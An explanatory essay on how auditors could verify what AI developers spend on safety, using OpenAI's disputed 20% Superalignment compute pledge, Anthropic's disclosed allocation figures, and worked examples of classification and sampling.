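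Patterns of chip activity can help auditors a little in distinguishing training from serving customers. A traditional training run keeps thousands of chips steadily busy for weeks, with constant traffic between them, while customer demand rises and falls during the day. But developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt problems and adjusting it based on the results. While the model attempts the problems, the chips do the same kind of work as when they serve customers. Employees' use of Claude to write code also looks almost identical to a customer's, though the first belongs under research or internal use and the second under the cost of revenue.

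To learn what computing jobs were for, the auditor has to sample them, read their code and settings, and promptly ask the engineers who started them what they were trying to do. Some jobs will have several purposes. If an engineer trains a model partly to make it better at programming and partly to make it refuse dangerous requests, the logs will show a single block of accelerator-hours, and the auditor will need a rule for dividing those hours before checking any claim about how much went to safety.

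## Verifying what an AI developer spends on safety

In 2023, OpenAI made the best-known promise about computing power for safety work, but it had no rule for which work would count. People still disagree about whether the company kept the promise.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a research team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. Alignment means making AI systems do what people intend, and the team aimed to solve it within four years for systems much smarter than people. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever wrote that the company was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. They called the team the company's "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams to contribute". They also said the team's work was in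 addition to what OpenAI was already doing to make current models such as ChatGPT safer.

The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI reset its compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but these people said managers routinely refused the team's requests.

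Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. Most said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried to remove Altman as chief executive, but one said it had existed from the start. They agreed about the amount, though. Leike also wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions.

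In 2026 the New Yorker put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware, Tech Brew reported.

After a group of US senators asked whether it would honour the pledge, OpenAI replied in the summer of 2024 that it had promised at least 20% of the computing resources it had secured to AI safety over several years, and was still upholding that commitment. It wrote that the pledge was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", not only to one team.

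The original announcement partly supports this reply. The promise was about controlling systems much smarter than people, and OpenAI said that many teams would contribute, so a fair count would include their work on that problem. But OpenAI had listed the safety of current models separately, so counting that work towards the 20% would go well beyond the wording of the promise.

### What the promise left open

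One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could mean 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the rest in the fourth.

Suppose a developer's chips can supply 200 million accelerator-hours a year when it makes such a promise, and its capacity then triples every year. Over four years it has 200, 600, 1,800 and 5,400 million accelerator-hours, or 8 billion in total. What it owes to safety depends on the reading:

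| Reading of "20%" | Owed in the first year | Owed over four years | Share of all compute over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all compute, including later purchases | 40 million | 1,600 million | 20% |
| 20% of the original capacity every year | 40 million | 160 million | 2% |
| 5% of the original capacity every year | 10 million | 40 million | 0.5% |
| 1% of the original capacity for three years, then 17% | 2 million | 40 million | 0.5% |

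The largest obligation the pledge could imply is 40 times the smallest. OpenAI's phrase "secured to date" seems to rule out the largest, but some readers would have missed this. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and wrote that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the computing power "it has secured over the next four years". "Secured" is also vague, because it could cover only the chips OpenAI was using that day or include chips it had ordered but not yet received.

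An auditor with only OpenAI's published sentence couldn't disprove the reading that most of the compute is due in the fourth year. On that reading, OpenAI could have given safety 1% or 2% so far and still keep its promise by July 2027. The reading is strained, because a team disbanded by its managers can't use compute that arrives three years later.

The pledge didn't specify the quality of the hardware either. Suppose a developer has 80 million accelerator-hours on old chips and 20 million on new ones that work three times as fast. If it gives safety researchers 20 million hours on old chips, they get 20% of the hours but only about 14% of the computing power (20 ÷ 140).

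Finally, the pledge didn't define which work counts as safety. Adding up the spending of safety teams might once have given a rough figure, but Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, reported that OpenAI had merged the Superalignment researchers into its wider research arm. Working alongside other researchers may help them influence new models, but it leaves no separate team whose spending can be counted. Tech Brew reported that Altman told the New Yorker OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". Auditors can't verify spending on safety-adjacent projects until someone defines the term.

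Verifying safety spending is therefore mainly a problem of classification. Even if OpenAI's logs correctly listed every job since July 2023, people could still disagree about which ones count as "safety".

### Consultants in New South Wales

State auditors in Australia have had the same difficulty with spending on consultants. In New South Wales, government agencies' annual reports must list each consulting engagement worth more than A$50,000. The state defines a consultant as someone who gives managers advice or recommendations to help them make decisions. This work must also reflect the consultant's independent view, be done mostly without the agency's direct supervision, and make up all or most of the contract.

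These tests leave room for judgement, since a firm that recommends a new computer system may also install it. The Audit Office of New South Wales' *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026) covers 26 of the state's largest agencies. Auditors looked at payments to suppliers known to provide consultancy alongside other services, and found at least A$18.3 million of consulting that agencies had not reported as such in their 2024 and 2025 annual reports. The agencies had recorded and paid these bills, but in a different category.

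The true figure may be higher. The auditors thought other contracts might also be consultancy, but the agencies disagreed, and several could not explain why they had left the payments out. In a sample of 85 suppliers, the agencies reported A$46.6 million of consulting but paid those firms A$607.7 million for services of all kinds. An outsider with only those two totals would know that consulting was between 8% and 100% of the payments. The auditors had to examine individual engagements to narrow that range.

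Agencies have some reason to underreport consulting, because the label brings extra purchasing rules and public criticism, so the Australian auditors searched other payments for consulting that agencies had left out. An AI developer that wants to look responsible has a reason to overreport safety work, so an auditor checking a safety claim should concentrate on the work the developer has included. The Audit Office of New South Wales also found that an agency that doesn't identify a consultancy at the outset won't apply the rules for consultancies. A developer should classify a job before it starts, when nobody yet knows whether the year's total will look good.

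### One set of logs, three answers

Training a model to follow instructions shows how much the definition of safety spending matters. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. OpenAI listed this method among its techniques for aligning AI. It can teach a model to refuse to help build a bomb, but it also makes the model better at writing emails, a skill customers pay for.

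Take the developer from the previous section, with 876 million accelerator-hours in a year, and suppose its logs show these projects:

| Project | Accelerator-hours | Control of future systems only | Safety research, testing and monitoring | Anything that reduces harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on controlling systems smarter than people | 8 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Research on how current models work inside | 6 million | No | Yes | Yes |
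| Tests for dangerous abilities | 10 million | No | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring the developer's own AI agents | 16 million | No | Yes | Yes |
| Blocking harmful requests from customers | 25 million | No | No | Yes |
| Training models to follow instructions | 80 million | No | No | Yes |
| Protecting model files from thieves | 1 million | No | No | Yes |
| **Share of all compute** | | **0.9%** | **4.6%** | **16.7%** |

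The developer could publish any of these percentages without reporting jobs that don't exist, and each definition is defensible. Someone worried about human extinction may care only about research on future systems, while a parent worried about what a chatbot tells a teenager may care more about blocking harmful requests.

Security spending is hard to classify as safety spending because a stolen model could be dangerous, but any company would protect files worth billions of dollars. Monitoring raises a different problem, because spending on it can rise without any agent getting more scrutiny. At Anthropic, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, and a monitoring system checked all their actions before they happened, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. If a developer doubles the number of agents and checks each one as carefully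 as before, its monitoring compute roughly doubles, which raises its safety spending.

A definition also needs a rule for jobs with several purposes. Suppose a training run uses 10 million accelerator-hours and 40% of its examples concern safety. If only jobs mainly about safety count, as in the Australian rule for consultancy, the run adds nothing to the safety total. If the developer divides the hours in proportion to the examples, the run adds 4 million. If the developer counts only the hours it would have saved by leaving out the safety examples, the run might add 3 million, because shared setup and testing would have used the same hours anyway. This last method gives the best idea of what the company gave up for safety, but it is harder to check than dividing by examples because it requires a guess about a training run that never happened.

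Some safety decisions are expensive but produce no computing jobs to tag. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. If a developer left 100,000 chips idle for two weeks while it fixed a safety problem, it would lose 33.6 million accelerator-hours, nearly as much as the 40 million it used for safety research, testing and monitoring in the table. A good report would list such pauses separately, because idle chips do no safety work even when there is a good reason to idle them.

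### What developers disclose

Anthropic has published the most useful figures so far. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released on 17 September 2026, proposes that developers report how they allocate compute. In the week of 13 to 20 July, about 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development went to safety. Within the part the company classed as AI-driven, the share was about 12%. Mint reported that the company plans to publish such figures regularly.

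Both percentages describe the same week at Anthropic, but one is twice the other because they have different denominators. Neither is a share of all the company's compute, since both denominators exclude the chips that serve customers. If research used about two-thirds of the total, as Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026 roughly suggests, 6% of research compute would be about 4% of all compute.

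Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reported that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) said the same figures covered safety work such as alignment, interpretability (the study of how models work inside) and evaluations. These descriptions cover different activities, and an auditor would need Anthropic's own classification rules to know which jobs it had counted.

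According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic considers its estimates conservative and acknowledges that there is no standard method. The figures may well be low, but nobody outside the company has confirmed them. One week is also a small sample of a year. A developer might run most of its tests for dangerous abilities just before releasing a model, so a week near a release could show several times the usual share.

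Compute is an incomplete measure too, because some safety research depends more on people than on chips. Suppose a developer spends $7 billion on research compute and $3 billion on researchers. If 6% of the compute and a quarter of the researchers' time go to safety, safety spending is $1.17 billion, or 11.7% of the $10 billion total. A report that gave only the compute share would understate this share by about half.

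The confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus that Reuters saw in September did not disclose how much the company spent on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. In the draft, the company warned investors that the returns on this spending were unclear and that safety research competed with model development for compute, money and skilled people. In the public version, safety research appears to fall within the research and internal-use costs, which outsiders can only estimate.

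A company may also want to report different figures to different readers, since shareholders may prefer a small safety budget and regulators and worried employees a large one. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's prospectus plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, perhaps to seem like a normal company. Using a single definition of safety spending in every document would make it harder to tailor the figures.

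### What outsiders ask for

Scorecards mostly rate developers' practices rather than their budgets. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on 37 indicators, such as whether outside experts tested a model before its release. None of them measures the share of money, staff or compute that goes to safety. The closest indicators cover a developer's technical safety research and its support for outside researchers.

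The index's reviewers found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. Measuring a safety team is much harder than judging whether one exists. The index credits Alibaba Cloud, for example, with a safety strategy that spans its Qwen model team and the company's security team. Anyone counting safety staff would have to decide whether to count everyone on the security team, including people who mostly protect ordinary cloud customers.

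In October 2023, a group of researchers including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton called on large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% is far below that, but the figures aren't directly comparable. The proposal concerns budgets, which include salaries, and "ethical use" could cover work on privacy or bias that Anthropic may not have counted.

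Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest a more limited measure in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. If AI systems automate so much AI research that the risks become severe, governments could give developers incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer. Officials would then need to know how much each developer had moved. Tax breaks and penalties would depend on the definition of safety spending, which is vague and already disputed in the press.

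The EU code requires that risk managers get appropriate resources. It sets no minimum, but checking compliance also requires a way to measure those resources. A regulator can ask for comparable figures before it sets a required percentage, and it would be wise to collect several years of them first, since nobody has good evidence that a third is better than a tenth or a half.

### An engagement that could test the claim

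An agreed-upon procedures engagement suits this problem because the developer and the people relying on the report can settle the definition before the accountant starts work. The accountant doesn't have to decide what safety means. A workable list of procedures would be:

1. Before the year begins, obtain the developer's published definition of safety spending. It should include examples of work that counts and work that doesn't, and a rule for jobs with several purposes.
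2. Check that the scheduling software won't start a job without a purpose tag. List every tag that someone changed later, with the date, the person and the reason.
3. Match total accelerator-hours to the cloud providers' records, separately for each type of chip.
4. Draw 400 random accelerator-hours from those tagged as safety and 300 from the other logged hours. Remove the tags and ask two independent experts to classify the jobs from their code, settings and project notes.
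5. Compare researchers' weekly time records with their answers to unannounced questions about what they are working on that day.
6. List all requests for compute from safety researchers, and say which ones managers refused.
7. Publish a low and a high figure for hours, staff time and money, along with the definition and the number of jobs on which the experts disagreed.

The experts should not work for the developer or a competitor. They will sometimes disagree, so the report needs a range. Suppose both experts accept 280 of the 400 hours tagged as safety, both reject 80, and they disagree on 40. Then 70% to 80% of the tagged hours count as safety. If the developer tagged 40 million, the supported figure is 28 million to 32 million, and sampling error could move each end by almost 2 million.

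Auditors measuring staff time spent on safety need records made during the year, because a questionnaire sent in December would rely on researchers' memories of March. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in a report on the risks of automated research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions, and noted that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately.

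The list of refused requests would have helped settle the OpenAI dispute. Together with the quarterly budgets and a list of the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023, it would have shown what the Superalignment team asked for and received. The accountant would still have needed records from other teams to test OpenAI's claim about the whole company.

Anthropic plans to let its embedded evaluators monitor metrics such as compute allocation, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators could carry out most of these procedures. But safety spending should be defined before they arrive, because otherwise they may have to accept whatever categories the company already uses.

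### How far the records can test a 20% claim

An auditor can sometimes reject a claim without explaining every missing hour. Suppose the developer with 876 million accelerator-hours says that 20% went to safety. Its logs account for 760 million hours, leaving 116 million unexplained, and it tagged 40 million of the logged hours as safety. Even if all the unexplained hours went to safety, the total would be 156 million, or about 18%.

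If none of the unexplained hours went to safety, the share is

40 ÷ 876 ≈ 4.6%.

If all of them did, it is

(40 + 116) ÷ 876 ≈ 17.8%.

The claim fails even if the auditor counts all the unexplained hours as safety work. The developer would then have at most 156 million accelerator-hours of safety work, and it would need about 175 million to reach 20%.

This result depends on the tags, and the developer could reply that its engineers had labelled some safety jobs as something else. To meet its claim, it would need another 19 million safety hours, or about 2.7% of the 720 million logged under other purposes. That error rate is plausible, so the auditor has to test the other hours too. If the experts find no safety work in the random sample of 300, the auditor can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of those hours, or 7.2 million, should have counted as safety work. The share then can't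 exceed about 18.6%, and the claim still fails. If they find safety work in nine of the 300, or 3%, the auditor can no longer reject the claim on this evidence.

Investigating the unexplained hours makes the test much stronger. In the previous section's example, 30 million of those hours turned out to be maintenance and 40 million were idle. That leaves 46 million that might have gone to safety, including jobs that crashed before the software logged them. The highest possible safety share drops to 9.8%. For the claim to be true, more than 12% of the other logged hours would have to be mislabelled safety work.

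A broader definition of safety work makes the developer's 20% claim much harder to reject. If the developer counts anything that reduces harm, including training models to follow instructions, it has 146 million accelerator-hours of safety work, not counting the 46 million hours that the investigation left unexplained. Depending on how many of those were also safety work, the share lies between 16.7% and 21.9%, so the auditor can't rule out 20%. Changing the definition adds 106 million hours, more than twice the unexplained total. A developer that didn't define safety work when it made its promise could choose the broad definition after seeing the result.

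### The case against counting spending

Safety spending measures a developer's effort, which may not make its models safer. A developer might spend $1 billion on tests that miss the most dangerous behaviour, while a competitor finds a cheap method that works. If that method halves the compute the competitor needs for testing, its safety spending falls even though its models are just as safe. A rule requiring a developer to spend a fixed percentage on safety would also push it to spend more on safety whenever it bought more chips, whether or not its researchers had a good use for them.

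Such a rule would also reward relabelling. Managers who need another five percentage points by December will find it much easier to relabel existing projects as safety work than to hire good researchers. This seems a good reason not to make the percentage a legal target, at least until people have tried the definition for a few years.

It is a weaker argument against checking the figures developers already use. OpenAI chose to promise compute, and this may have influenced researchers deciding where to work and officials deciding whether to regulate. Finding out whether the company kept its word is useful even if nobody knows how much the promised 20% would have improved safety. Compute also affects what researchers can attempt. Kahn reported that the compute shortage had kept the Superalignment team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

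Auditors can detect much of the relabelling if they also publish figures for neighbouring categories. Suppose safety work rises from 40 million accelerator-hours to 90 million in a year, while training models to follow instructions falls from 80 million to 30 million. If the same people are running the same kinds of jobs, the developer has probably moved work from one category to the other. Auditors can also apply last year's definition of safety work to this year's jobs and publish both results. In this example, the total under the old definition would still be close to 40 million.
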